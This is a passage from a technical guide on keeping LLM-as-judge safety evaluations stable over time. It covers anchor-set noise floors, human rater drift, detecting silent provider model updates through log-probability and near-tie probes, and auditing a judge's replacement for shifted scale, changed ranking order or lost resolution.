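Much smaller sets can work for other purposes. In Zhang and Yang's stress tests, about 24 stratified anchors were enough for an audit of roughly 200 calls, run before a new judge takes over. But their judges gave graded scores and their audit is designed to detect large changes, so this number can't be used to choose the size of a set meant to detect a ten-point fall in a true-positive rate.

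### A false alarm built into the selection

Choosing anchors by the judge's own earlier verdicts can make an unchanged judge appear to drift. Suppose the judge from the earlier examples, with a true-positive rate of 90%, a false-positive rate of 5% and a prevalence of 10%, makes independent errors on each run. A team picks 100 outputs that it flagged and 100 that it didn't. About a third of the flagged outputs are harmless ones flagged by chance, and most of these will pass on the next run. The unchanged judge would then flag only about 68 of the 200 items instead of 100, and a paired test would show a large shift towards leniency. Real judges repeat many of their errors, so the apparent shift would be smaller but in the same direction.

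In *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift*, Donoghue and Sgammato (2025) simulated the regrading of old exam answers under 78,750 conditions. Paired tests raised far too many false alarms when equal numbers of answers were picked from each old score, but the false-alarm rate was under control when the selection followed the natural distribution of scores. Comparing the later scores with a second set of scores from the original occasion, separately for each original score, kept the average false-alarm rate near 2% under every selection plan.

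With an LLM judge, a team can get the same protection with less effort by selecting items using one run, discarding that run's verdicts, and taking the baseline from new runs.

### The noise floor

The noise floor is how much an unchanged judge's results vary when it grades the same items again. A team can measure it by running the judge on the anchor set perhaps ten times before monitoring starts. Spreading the runs over a week or so also captures variation in how the provider serves the model.

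For each pair of runs of the unchanged judge, the team calculates the share of harmful items that got different verdicts, then averages these shares to get d. With n harmful items, the difference in true-positive rate between two such runs has a standard deviation of √(d/n). Differences of up to about 1.96 standard deviations are normal variation between runs, and a real change has to be about 2.8 standard deviations to have an 80% chance of being detected.

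| Verdicts that differ between runs | Normal variation, 108 items | Smallest change detectable 80% of the time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4% | ±3.8 points | 5.4 points |
| 16% | ±7.5 points | 10.8 points |

The last column is approximate, because a changed judge may be noisier or steadier than the old one. If the noise floor is zero, a single changed verdict shows that something is different.

Repeating runs lowers the threshold without requiring new labels. Comparing the average of ten baseline runs with the average of five current ones reduces it from 10.8 points to 4.2. These thresholds apply only to change on the anchors themselves. Repeating runs doesn't make the 108 items represent a wider range of outputs, so claims about the judge's true-positive rate in general still need the sample sizes in the previous tables.

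Ignoring the noise floor can make a change look much bigger than it is. When Zhang and Yang replaced Qwen 3.5 with Qwen 3.6, 37% of the proposals in the top 30% changed. Only 12 percentage points of that exceeded the turnover between two runs of the same version, so about two thirds of the apparent effect was noise. Noise also differs greatly between judges. The rank correlation between two runs ranged from 0.68 to 0.82 for most versions, but was only 0.34 for Mistral Small 3.1.

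### When the human standard moves

Freezing the labels keeps later changes in human labelling from affecting the anchor results. A labelling mistake lowers the measured baseline but can't by itself produce a trend. Changes in human labelling still matter when the team labels new items, such as a fresh sample of traffic or replacement anchors. If reviewers have become more lenient, an unchanged judge will appear to flag too much.

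School testing has dealt with scoring drift for decades. In the United States, the federal statistics agency NCES runs the National Assessment of Educational Progress, in which people score millions of written answers. Current scorers regrade a pool of answers from an earlier assessment, and the scoring system compares the new scores with the old ones. NCES's *Score Range and Percentage of Exact Agreement for the Constructed-Response Items* covers one such exercise, in which scorers in 2020 regraded nine-year-olds' reading answers from 2012. Within each year, a second person scores a random sample of 500 to 1,000 answers per question, and supervisors review about 5% of each scorer's work.

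NCES judges the regrading against the agreement that scorers reached in the earlier year. It says that for questions with two or three score levels, agreement across years should be within 8 percent of that figure, and Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, should be above 0.7. For longer scales, agreement should be within 10 percent and kappa above 0.6.

Tolerances like these are too loose for safety labels. Suppose agreement falls from 90% to 83%, which the rule allows. If all the new disagreements are outputs that reviewers used to call harmful and now call harmless, the share labelled harmful has dropped by seven points. Center for Assessment's *Understanding and Mitigating Rater Inaccuracies in Educational Assessment Scoring* makes the general point that agreement statistics can't establish the size or type of rater errors. A safety team should also count the changes in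 each direction, using the same paired test as for the judge.

A practical version is to mix about 50 old items into the reviewers' normal queue each month without flagging them as old. These items should come from a reserve that reviewers rarely see, or the reviewers will start to remember them.

Measurement Inc.'s *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program* describes essay scorers who became slightly stricter on some traits and moderately more lenient on others. The cumulative effect on students was less than one point on scales spanning 432 to 582 points. This is reassuring about trained exam scorers, but it may not apply to safety labels, each of which is one decision about one output, often made by someone with less training. A student's result averages over many questions, and drift in opposite directions can cancel out.

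Policy changes are easier to handle because the team knows when they happen. Reviewers relabel the anchor set under the new policy, and the team keeps both sets of labels. The team can then compare the judge's stored January verdicts with the new labels without running the judge again. If those verdicts agree less with the new labels than with the old ones, the policy change accounts for that part of the drop.

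### Modelling raters and judges on one scale

Majority votes treat all labellers as interchangeable, although some are consistently stricter than others. Item response models, which come from educational testing, estimate these differences. For a harmful-or-harmless label, the simplest version is

log-odds that a rater labels an output harmful = harm level of the output − threshold of the rater

A rater with a threshold of 0 has a 62% chance of labelling an output with a harm level of 0.5 "harmful", while a rater with a threshold of 1 has a 38% chance. The many-facet Rasch model extends this to rating scales and several criteria by also subtracting a difficulty for each criterion and a threshold for each step on the scale. Researchers call the rater's threshold "severity", which is confusing in safety work because a "severe" rater gives low scores and so flags less if high scores mean harm.

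*Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) fits such a model to 15 people's ratings of summaries from 19 sources, mostly AI systems. Some raters were consistently strict or lenient, and one also kept mostly to the middle of the scale. T5 had the highest raw average among the AI systems. After the correction, two models trained on human feedback scored higher than both T5 and the summaries written by people.

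The rater diagnosis is more convincing than the new ranking. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish could not estimate a joint model, so they fitted the model separately for each source, and it is unclear whether the corrected scores share a common scale. They call the work a proof of concept. Their advice on data collection is still useful. Three to five people should rate each output, and the raters' assignments must overlap. If one group labels only January's outputs and another only June's, no statistical model can distinguish a stricter group from a more harmful batch.

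An LLM judge can be treated as another rater alongside the humans. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, took a hate-speech scale built from the labels of 11,143 people, fixed the human estimates for 70 heavily labelled comments, and placed nine LLMs on the scale. In a wider group of 33 models, more capable ones tended to have higher thresholds for calling something hateful (correlation 0.52). Repeating this placement every month would directly measure whether a judge has become stricter or more lenient. Sachdeva and Boudol also found that high agreement can hide a faulty scale. On a question about violence, the LLMs agreed well with each other (0.758 on Krippendorff's alpha, another measure that corrects for chance), yet the steps of the response scale were out of order.

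A single threshold per rater is sometimes too simple. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) adds rater effects that change over time and applies the model to a clinical skills exam. *Modeling Multi-Rates Behavior with Bayesian Nonparametric MIRT* groups raters who share a view of what makes a text racist and gives each group its own severity scale. This suits disputes about values, where averaging would produce a label that neither side agrees with. For a plain anchor set, three labels per item are probably too few to fit these models. A table of how often each rater labels the shared items harmful will show who is unusually strict or lenient.

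### Refreshing the set

An anchor set goes out of date when attackers find new methods, new target systems write differently, or the policy adds a category of harm. It also needs replacing if the items leak into training data or someone uses them to tune the prompt. Don-Yehiya and colleagues similarly conclude that reference models have to keep pace with the systems they help to rank.

Replacing the whole set at once prevents comparison with earlier results. Replacing about a quarter of the items at a time is safer, with the same judge grading the old and new versions several times each in the same week. Suppose the judge catches 88% of the harmful items in the old version and 80% in the new one. The eight-point gap reflects harder items, and 80% becomes the new baseline. If the judge catches 74% on the new version three months later, its catch rate has dropped by six points, not fourteen.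 Each comparison between versions has sampling error, which accumulates over successive replacements, so a small core of original items should stay in the set as long as it remains secure.

The refresh should not coincide with a change of judge, prompt or policy, because the team could not tell which change affected the results. Sometimes a break in the series is unavoidable. When the national writing assessment moved to computers in 2011, NCES reported no cross-year scoring reliability for it, because results from the new format could not be placed on the old scale. A safety team may likewise have to start a new series if its target system changes from a chatbot to an agent that uses tools.

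## Checking whether the model behind the judge has changed

Grading a whole anchor set every hour would cost too much, but a team that grades it monthly can't tell which of the month's verdicts came after a change. Between gradings, the team can send short, fixed requests to the judge's endpoint around the clock and check whether the replies shift. These probes are cheap and require no human labels.

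### How a model can change under a fixed name

Many model names are aliases, and the provider decides which version an alias points to. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) audited nine providers and found that DeepSeek had offered the name deepseek-chat since May 2024 while moving it through several model versions. Anthropic and Google document aliases that move to newer versions. A snapshot name is safer because it should always refer to one fixed model, but only five of the nine providers document one. Only two list the snapshots their aliases currently point to. *Auditing and Repairing LLM-as-Judge Failures in a Production Text-to-SQL Pipeline* (2026), which used judges from several companies in April and May, could pin OpenAI's models by date but not Anthropic's or Google's.

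Even if a model's dated name stays the same, the provider may still change things that affect its replies. It can quantise the model (store its weights with less precision to save memory), rewrite a hidden system prompt, adjust a safety filter or move the model to other hardware. None of the nine providers published enough information for an outsider to confirm that the model behind the endpoint is the one described in the provider's safety documents.

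Some changes are accidental. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne et al., 2026) reports that infrastructure bugs at Anthropic degraded Claude's responses in 2025 and went undetected for weeks, even though they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at the peak.

A fault that affects only some requests is hard to see in a judge's results. Suppose a judge normally catches 90% of harmful outputs, but only 50% when the fault occurs. If the fault affects 16% of requests, the judge's true-positive rate falls to 83.6%. A drop of 6.4 points on 108 harmful anchors is within normal variation for the noisier of the two judges in the noise-floor example.

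Providers also withdraw models. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (Sarkar, 2026) compared eight open models through a commercial endpoint, and four were no longer available within ten weeks. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) had twelve judges grade the same 12 essays at the start, middle and end of a study. One of them, Claude Sonnet 4, became unavailable partway through and failed all 12 probes. A retirement is easy to notice, but once it happens, the old judge can no longer be run alongside its replacement.

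### Why identical requests can get different replies

The simplest check, resending a request after a week and comparing the new reply with the old one, doesn't work on most endpoints. It fails even at temperature 0, where the model always picks the most probable token.

Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces the problem to rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. With three significant digits, 1000 + 4 rounds back to 1000, and adding another 4 changes nothing. But if the two 4s are added first, the total is 1008, which rounds to 1010. A server processes requests from many users in batches, and the batch size affects how the chip splits up its sums. Other customers' traffic can therefore alter the last digits of a judge's logits. This usually makes no difference, but it can change which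 token is most probable when two are almost tied.

Thinking Machines sent the same prompt to a Qwen3 model 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different replies. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". A judge that writes out its reasoning has many more points at which its replies can diverge than one that answers with a single word.

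Hardware and batch size can also change a model's results. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran four models at temperature 0 on twelve combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size. One small reasoning model's accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition had a standard deviation of 9.2 percentage points, or about three of the competition's 30 questions. On a larger set of mathematics problems, the standard deviation was 1.0 point. Calculating with 32-bit instead of 16-bit numbers removed nearly all of the variation.

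A useful test therefore has to ask whether replies from two dates differ more than replies from the same date do.

### Tracking log-probabilities

The most sensitive cheap test uses log-probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gives to possible next tokens. These reveal small shifts long before the chosen token changes. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, use the following procedure:

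1. Send the one-letter prompt "x" and request a single token of output, along with the log-probabilities of the most likely candidates. Endpoints that support this return between 5 and 20.
2. Collect several replies from each of the two periods, for example ten from each.
3. Average each token's log-probability within each period. If a token is missing from a reply, use the lowest value in that reply.
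4. Take the absolute difference between the two averages for each token, and average these differences over all tokens:

   S = (1 / number of tokens) × sum over tokens of |average in period 2 − average in period 1|

5. Shuffle the replies into two random groups of the original sizes and recompute S. Repeat this many times. The p-value is the share of shuffles in which S is at least as large as the real one.

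Suppose only two tokens appear, with average log-probabilities of −0.50 and −1.20 in January and −0.58 and −1.10 in June. The absolute differences are 0.08 and 0.10, so S, their average, is 0.09. If only 4 of 1,000 shuffles produce a value at least that large, p is 0.004, and the endpoint has almost certainly changed.

Even a meaningless prompt can reveal a change in a safety judge. Fine-tuning (further training) and quantisation typically alter weights throughout the model, which affects its replies to every prompt.

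To compare methods, Chauvin and colleagues made 290 altered versions of five open models by fine-tuning them, deleting weights or adding noise. They measured each method's accuracy by AUC, the chance that a changed model gets a higher test score than an unchanged one. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

| Method | AUC (95% interval) | Yearly cost of hourly sampling |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Log-probabilities of one token | 0.915 (0.864–0.958) | $0.14 |
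| Accuracy on 100 algebra questions | 0.878 (0.802–0.944) | $332 |
| Model equality testing (25 prompts, 50-token replies) | 0.670 (0.612–0.731) | $146 |

The first two intervals overlap, so the accuracy advantage of log-probabilities is less certain than the savings. The costs are based on GPT-4.1's prices, and the token counts imply that $0.14 a year covers one request an hour. At that rate, collecting ten new replies takes ten hours. A team that wants a faster alarm can send ten requests an hour for less than $2 a year.

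Chauvin and colleagues also tracked 189 commercial endpoints hourly for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. An endpoint-year in the table is one endpoint tracked for one year.

| Provider | Changes found | Endpoints tracked | Changes per endpoint-year | Endpoint-years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fireworks | 9 | 14 | 2.2 | 4.1 |
| Lambda | 6 | 18 | 1.9 | 3.2 |
| Azure | 2 | 4 | 1.3 | 1.6 |
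| Crusoe | 1 | 4 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| Nebius | 7 | 36 | 0.9 | 8.2 |
| Chutes | 11 | 71 | 0.8 | 13.0 |
| xAI | 1 | 14 | 0.4 | 2.8 |
| OpenAI | 0 | 19 | 0 | 6.9 |
| Hyperbolic | 0 | 8 | 0 | 1.8 |
| DeepSeek | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.1 |

These rates probably miss many small changes. Chauvin and colleagues compared each day's replies with the previous day's and counted a change only if S exceeded 1.0, meaning token probabilities had moved by a factor of about 2.7 on average. S also had to be at least 12 standard deviations above its recent mean. They counted no changes on OpenAI's endpoints, which is encouraging, but with only 6.9 endpoint-years of data, the true rate of such changes could be as high as about 0.4 a year.

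No provider confirmed any of the changes Chauvin and colleagues asked about. Lambda and Nebius declined to share details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly. Fireworks and xAI didn't reply.

Teams should also compare the judge's new replies with a fixed baseline from the week the judge first graded the anchor set. Comparing only neighbouring days can miss a change that the provider rolls out gradually.

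The main obstacle is access. Only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log-probabilities. Hsiao's survey showed that Claude and the newer Gemini models don't offer them. In September 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models also began rejecting requests for fewer than 16 tokens through OpenRouter, although OpenAI's own API still accepted them.

### Tracking endpoints that return only text

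Without log-probabilities, a test has to rely on the output text. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) collect about ten replies to each of 25 prompts from both a reference model and the endpoint. For each pair of replies to the same prompt, they count the positions that hold the same token. If pairs from the same source match more often than pairs from different sources, the two models behave differently. A permutation test can show whether the gap is larger than chance would produce.

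The test caught a median of 77.4% of alterations such as quantisation and watermarking (adding a hidden statistical pattern to the text). In summer 2024, it flagged 11 of 31 commercial Llama endpoints as different from the weights Meta had released, for less than $1 per audit. If a judge has open weights, a team can therefore check that the endpoint serves the released weights at the start and that it doesn't change later.

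Running this test every hour is expensive, and its AUC of 0.670 in the comparison above shows that it misses many small changes. B3IT, the method in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, is much cheaper because it uses prompts for which the two most probable first tokens of the reply are nearly tied.

The arithmetic of temperature explains why near-ties are so sensitive. If two tokens' logits differ by a gap g, the model picks the leading one with probability

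p = 1 / (1 + exp(−g / temperature))

Suppose a small update widens the logit gap between the top two tokens by 0.05. If the tokens were exactly tied, the favored one's probability rises from 50% to only 51.2% at temperature 1, which would take thousands of replies to detect. At temperature 0.01, it rises from 50% to 99.3%, which a handful of replies is enough to detect. An ordinary prompt wouldn't reveal the update at this temperature, because a token that already leads by 5 is chosen essentially every time, both before and after the update.

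Rounding creates exact ties between tokens, which would otherwise almost never happen. Variation in how the server handles requests then makes the reply alternate between the tied tokens. B3IT therefore relies on the same variation that makes a simple comparison of texts unreliable.

To set up the method, Chauvin and colleagues send many one-token prompts three times each at temperature 0 and keep the prompts whose replies don't all start with the same word. They choose five of these and sample each one 50 times as a reference. For each later check, they collect three replies per prompt and calculate the total variation distance (half the sum of the absolute differences in token frequencies) between these replies and the reference.

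Suppose the reference replies to a prompt are split evenly between two words. If the endpoint hasn't changed, three new replies usually split two to one, for a distance of 0.17. A quarter of the time all three agree by chance, for a distance of 0.5. The average distance is therefore 0.25. If an update has made the model always reply with the same one of the two words, the distance is always 0.5. Averaging over five prompts and several days separates the two cases.

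B3IT reached an AUC of 0.90 on altered open models, and running it hourly would cost $2.20 a year at GPT-4.1's prices. The closest text-only alternative, a version of model equality testing at temperature 0, reached 0.88 and would cost $67.

Chauvin and colleagues then found at least one near-tie on 78% of 131 commercial endpoints, including some that required extra reasoning tokens. They couldn't test two endpoints that hid the model's reasoning, including the first token. In a separate trial, they checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. Together AI's public changelog confirmed one of these changes, a redirect of requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different model with 14 billion.

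None of the 131 endpoints cost more than $0.50 per million tokens on average, so the 78% may not apply to the expensive proprietary models that many teams use as judges. Near-ties are also specific to a model, so a team has to find new ones after each change.

*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes Stability Monitor, which checks for changes using a fixed set of ordinary prompts. Each check requires 800 short requests. In controlled tests, the monitor detected a new model, version, serving program or quantisation at the next hourly check, but took 18 checks to detect a temperature change from 0.7 to 0.6.

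If a text-based tracker raises no alarm, that is only moderate evidence that the model behind the judge hasn't changed. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025), none of the three text-based tests could reliably detect 8-bit quantisation of a Gemma or a Mistral model.

### What an alarm means for the verdicts

Many real changes to a model have little effect on how it grades as a judge. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found that quantised models scored about as well on benchmarks as the originals. When Stability Monitor flagged an endpoint at the provider Parasail in December 2025, Parasail confirmed that it had switched hardware suppliers after a machine failed. Such a change may not alter any verdicts. An alarm alone therefore doesn't justify discarding results, but it is a reason to have the judge grade the anchor set again.

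A probe can also miss a change that matters. The prompt "x" is unlikely to trigger a safety filter, so tracking it would not reveal that a provider had started to block the disturbing text a safety judge has to read. A provider could also send long or difficult requests to a different model and leave short ones untouched. Adding a few probes that use the full judge prompt with borderline anchors is a sensible precaution. An anchor for which "harmful" and "harmless" are nearly tied is as sensitive as a B3IT prompt and directly relevant to the verdicts.

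Probing the endpoint cannot detect that an unchanged judge makes more mistakes on new kinds of input or is less well calibrated on them, as WildGuard is.

If nobody was tracking the endpoint, it is also hard to establish afterwards what happened. In *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics*, Liu (2026) used a dated snapshot of GPT-4o, reached through a reseller, to evaluate an AI agent that adapted to GPT-4o's preferences. Liu measured how far preferences learned on one type of task carried over to another. This measure averaged 1.18 over eight runs in May 2026 and was exactly zero in all eight runs in June. Liu attributed the change to a silent update to GPT-4o. But on June 27, five runs with the same snapshot through a different reseller gave 1.25, close to the May result. A fault at the first reseller or in the experiment's software would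 explain the zeros at least as well, since exact zeros in eight runs of a random process look more like failed requests than a change in preferences. Hourly probes through both resellers could have helped identify the cause.

### Fixed weights, dated snapshots or tracking

| Option | Protects against | Remaining risks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Self-hosting fixed weights | Silent new versions and retirement | New hardware or software, accidental file changes |
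| Dated snapshot | Planned moves of an alias | Serving changes, faults, retirement |
| Tracking | Nothing directly, but gives changes an approximate date | Small changes, faults that hit few requests, changes that spare the probes |

Self-hosting the judge gives a team the most control. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) points out that a known version of an open model stays fixed, whereas research on a closed model can no longer be replicated once the provider retires it. A team that hosts its own judge can also make its replies reproducible, so that the simple comparison of texts works. When Thinking Machines used GPU routines that add numbers in the same order for every batch size, all 1,000 replies were identical. In a separate speed test, these routines increased the time needed to process 1,000 short requests from 26 seconds to 42. However,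 the team has to run the hardware and can use only open models, which may not be the best judges for its task.

Self-hosted files can also change unexpectedly. *Governed Self-Improvement for a Local-First Security Analyzer* (2026) describes a comparison of models for a security tool called Tantular. In the middle of a run, the program Ollama automatically switched two models to new weight files. One of the new files was identical to Tantular's own weights, so the comparison was partly between Tantular and itself. The test software had recorded the files' digests (short codes that identify their exact contents) only at the start. It now records them again after each model's run, and the developers plan to store one with every response.

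The log should include the digest along with the rest of the setup. The description of the self-hosted Qwen judge in *Auditing and Repairing LLM-as-Judge Failures in a Production Text-to-SQL Pipeline* is a good template. It lists the weights, the serving program, the GPU and the maximum reply length, and notes that reasoning and quantisation were off.

If only a proprietary model judges well enough, a dated snapshot with hourly tracking is the best substitute. The tracking should use the same account, region and reseller as the judge, because a different route may lead to different hardware or a different model. The team should check its contract, since six of the nine providers that Abraham and Bucknall audited restrict benchmarking or competitive use in ways that may discourage outside testing. The provider can still withdraw the snapshot, so the team should look up its planned retirement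 date before the evaluation begins and save every raw reply with its date.

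## Comparing an old judge with its replacement

Most long evaluations eventually have to change their judge because the provider retires the model, a cheaper one appears, or the team rewrites the prompt. Unlike a silent update, a planned change lets the team run both judges side by side. The new judge's verdicts shouldn't count until both judges have graded the same frozen outputs several times.

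In one of the two main studies of version changes, judges scored research proposals. In the other, they mostly chose the better of two answers to ordinary requests. Both studies show how a judge can change, but neither used safety verdicts, so their numbers don't apply to a judge of harm.

### Why equal totals are not enough

Suppose an old and a new judge grade 200 anchors, half of them harmful according to human labels.

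| | New judge: harmful | New judge: harmless | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Old judge: harmful | 78 | 20 | 98 |
| Old judge: harmless | 22 | 80 | 102 |
| Total | 100 | 100 | 200 |

The old judge flags 98 outputs and the new one flags 100, so the flagged share moves by one point. Yet 42 verdicts, or 21%, have flipped. McNemar's test on the whole table doesn't help, because it only asks whether the flips lean in one direction. It compares 20 with 22 and gives a p-value of 0.88. The problem appears when the team splits the table by human label:

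| Human label | Both flag | Only old flags | Only new flags | Neither flags | Old judge's rate | New judge's rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful (100) | 74 | 16 | 4 | 6 | 90% | 78% |
| Harmless (100) | 4 | 4 | 18 | 74 | 8% | 22% |

The true-positive rate has fallen by 12 points (p = 0.012) and the false-positive rate has risen by 14 (p = 0.004). The totals match only because the set has equal numbers of harmful and harmless outputs, so the extra misses and extra false alarms cancel. If the same rates held on live traffic where 10% of outputs were harmful, the flagged share would rise from 16.2% to 27.6%, and the judge would miss more than twice as many harmful outputs as before.

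Some of the 42 flips are noise. A judge that changes 4% of its verdicts between runs would flip about 8 of these 200 when rerun, and one that changes 16% would flip about 32. The total therefore means little without knowing how much verdicts vary between runs of the same judge. The lopsided splits within each label are better evidence, since random variation would cause flips about equally in both directions.

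A real swap followed a similar pattern. SpeechMap, a project that tests whether language models will write contentious speech on request, replaced GPT-4o with Grok-4.1-fast as its judge, mainly to save money. The project regraded 569,000 responses from 269 models. The share of requests that the models fulfilled moved only from 63.76% to 63.62%, but about 31,000 verdicts changed. About 11,100 went from "complete" to "evasive" and about 9,600 went the other way.

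The cancellation did not hold for individual models. Measured compliance rose by 10.6 points for Microsoft's Phi-3-mini and fell by 8.0 points for Google's Gemma 3 27B. SpeechMap found that the new judge scored small, older models with messy output more generously. A team that swaps its judge should therefore build the two-by-two table for each target system as well as for the whole set.

SpeechMap published the analysis and kept all the old verdicts, which is good practice. Its evidence that the new judge is accurate is weaker. The reference labels started as GPT-4o's verdicts, and SpeechMap revised them after reviewing 60 items on which the candidate judges broadly disagreed with GPT-4o. A candidate's score against these labels therefore partly measures its agreement with other models.

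### Are newer judges stricter?

Many teams expect a newer judge to be harsher. Zhang and Yang tested this with 348 proposals based on submissions to machine-learning conferences, for which they had human reviewers' soundness scores. The set had 48 anchors, 80 proposals used in experiments on the judges' prompts and 220 others. Three pairs of open-weight models, each with an older and a newer version, scored the proposals. Zhang and Yang preregistered the study in six stages, fixing the prompts, settings and analysis code for each stage before collecting any of its scores. They later added two pairs of commercial models.

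The table gives the shift in average score, measured in standard deviations (SD). Separation is the gap between the average scores of clean and flawed anchors, relative to the spread within each group.

| Old and new judge | Shift on anchors | Shift on other proposals | Separation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 3.5 → 3.6 | 0.31 more lenient | 0.33 more lenient | 1.88 → 3.17 |
| Gemma 3 → 4 | 0.30 stricter | 0.11 stricter | 1.00 → 3.92 |
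| Mistral Small 3.1 → 3.2 | 0.65 more lenient | 0.45 more lenient | 0.73 → 0.24 |
| GPT-5.4 → GPT-5.5 | 0.45 stricter | 0.73 stricter | 3.52 → 3.11 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash → Pro | 0.42 more lenient | not tested | 1.78 → 2.12 |

Three of the five replacements were more lenient. Gemma's shift was only suggestive, because it was not significant after correction for multiple tests and its interval on the other proposals included zero. Five pairs are too few to show which direction is more common, but they are enough to reject the rule that newer judges are stricter.

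An average can also hide opposite changes. Gemma 4 was 0.80 SD stricter than Gemma 3 on the third of proposals that human reviewers liked least and 0.43 SD more lenient on the third they liked most, and these differences largely cancelled out. If a safety judge changed in the same way, it would become stricter about some outputs and more lenient about others, but its average score would change little.

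Zhang and Yang tested whether a version gap arises because the newer model knows more about the subject. They gave both versions of Qwen and Gemma the same list of facts about each proposal. The gap shrank by only 0.06 SD, with an interval that included zero. Lists of irrelevant facts shrank it at least as much, so the small effect probably came from the format of the prompt. Adding background information to a judge's prompt is therefore unlikely to restore the old scores, though facts chosen by experts might do better than these model-written lists.

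### Moved scale, changed order and lost resolution

Zhang and Yang describe a judge's score as

score = g(w · z + b)

Here z is the judge's assessment of the output on each criterion, w holds the criteria weights, b is an offset, and g is a function that turns the result into a point on the scale. A new version of the judge can change any of these, and the remedy depends on which one changed.

If only b changes, every score shifts in the same direction and the order stays the same, so a correction fitted on the anchors can convert old scores into new ones.

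A new judge can rank responses differently from the old one if it weights the same criteria differently. For example, the old version might base 70% of its harm score on how detailed the instructions are and 30% on how severe the result would be, while the new version reverses those weights.

| Output | Detail | Severity | Old score | New score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
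| B | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

The old judge scored two outputs at 0.60, but the new judge gave them different scores. No formula can calculate both new scores from the old score alone, so the team has to regrade the old outputs with the new judge or keep using the old judge.

If g becomes nearly flat, the judge gives almost everything the same score, and no correction can recover the lost distinctions.

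Zhang and Yang propose checking for these failures in order of seriousness:

| Failure | Test on the anchors | Remedy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lost resolution | More than half the scores are identical, or separation is below 0.30 | Don't use the new judge |
| Changed order | The two versions' rankings agree less than either version agrees with itself | Regrade old outputs, or keep the old judge |
| Moved scale | More than 10% of outputs cross the cutoff between pass and fail | Fit a correction on the anchors |

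They set the thresholds by convention and formalised them after seeing much of the data, so the numbers are only a starting point.

A judge that gives only binary verdicts needs slightly different checks. If its whole scale shifts, its true-positive and false-positive rates rise or fall together. In the 200-anchor example, one fell while the other rose, so such a shift can't explain the result. If the judge had lost resolution, the two rates would be nearly equal, because it would flag harmless outputs about as often as harmful ones. The test for identical scores makes sense only on a balanced anchor set or on the underlying probabilities, because if 95% of live traffic is harmless, even a good judge gives most of it the same verdict.

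### How a working model lost its scale

Mistral Small 3.2 is the clearest case of lost resolution. It gave the same score to 93% of the 300 proposals outside the anchor set. Its average score rose, so a team that looked only at averages would have concluded that the new judge was more lenient and might have tried to correct for the leniency.

Its replies otherwise looked normal. All 252 replies that Zhang and Yang checked parsed without failure, and the written justifications were specific to each proposal. When they asked the model only to list defects, its defect counts separated clean from flawed anchors better than Mistral 3.1's did. The model failed at turning its assessment into a number. A safety team that spot-checked its explanations would have found them reasonable.

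Changing the temperature made almost no difference. Rewording the prompt without changing its meaning raised the SD of the scores from 0.31 to 0.53, still far below the old judge's 0.87 with the same wording. On 48 samples of Python code, half with bugs, the new version's scores didn't collapse at all. A replacement therefore has to pass the audit with the team's own prompt, on the kind of output it will grade.

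### Rank agreement within and between versions

The test for changed order relies on comparing each judge with itself. Zhang and Yang had every open-weight judge score the proposals twice and measured agreement with Kendall's tau. Tau is roughly the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders.

| Old and new judge | Old with itself | New with itself | Old with new |
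| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 3.5 → 3.6 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| Gemma 3 → 4 | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.51 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 → 3.2 | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.19 |
| GPT-5.4 → GPT-5.5 | not tested | 0.82 | 0.66 |

Mistral 3.2 agreed with itself far better than its predecessor did, but only because it nearly always gave the same score.

The study found that the Mistral update changed 59% of the proposals ranked in the top 30%, but this turnover is much less well established than the collapse onto one score. Because 86% of pairs are tied, which proposals reach the top 30% depends largely on how ties are broken. In a later analysis, Zhang and Yang found turnover of 34% to 52% for the three open-weight updates. Mistral 3.1 was also noisy, with 38% turnover between two of its own runs.

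The GPT pair served as a check on the audit, because Zhang and Yang had fixed the thresholds before collecting the pair's scores. GPT-5.5 passed the test for resolution. On 12.5% of the anchors, the two versions' scores fell on different sides of the cutoff, so the audit recommended a correction. When both versions then scored the 220 other proposals, they disagreed on 32.7% of them. A correction fitted on the anchors reduced the disagreement to 19.1%.

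This supports the audit's ability to detect a change, but it also exposes two weaknesses. The anchors understated the GPT shift, whereas they had overstated Gemma's. The check also left out the test for changed order. On the anchors, rank agreement was 0.85 between the two GPT versions, and 0.89 and 0.92 when each was compared with itself. Applied strictly, the order test would have required regrading here and for every other pair in the rank agreement table that has both self-comparisons. That includes Qwen, which Zhang and Yang treat mainly as a moved scale. In practice, a team needs to know how much reordering it can tolerate, and the audit doesn't provide a threshold.

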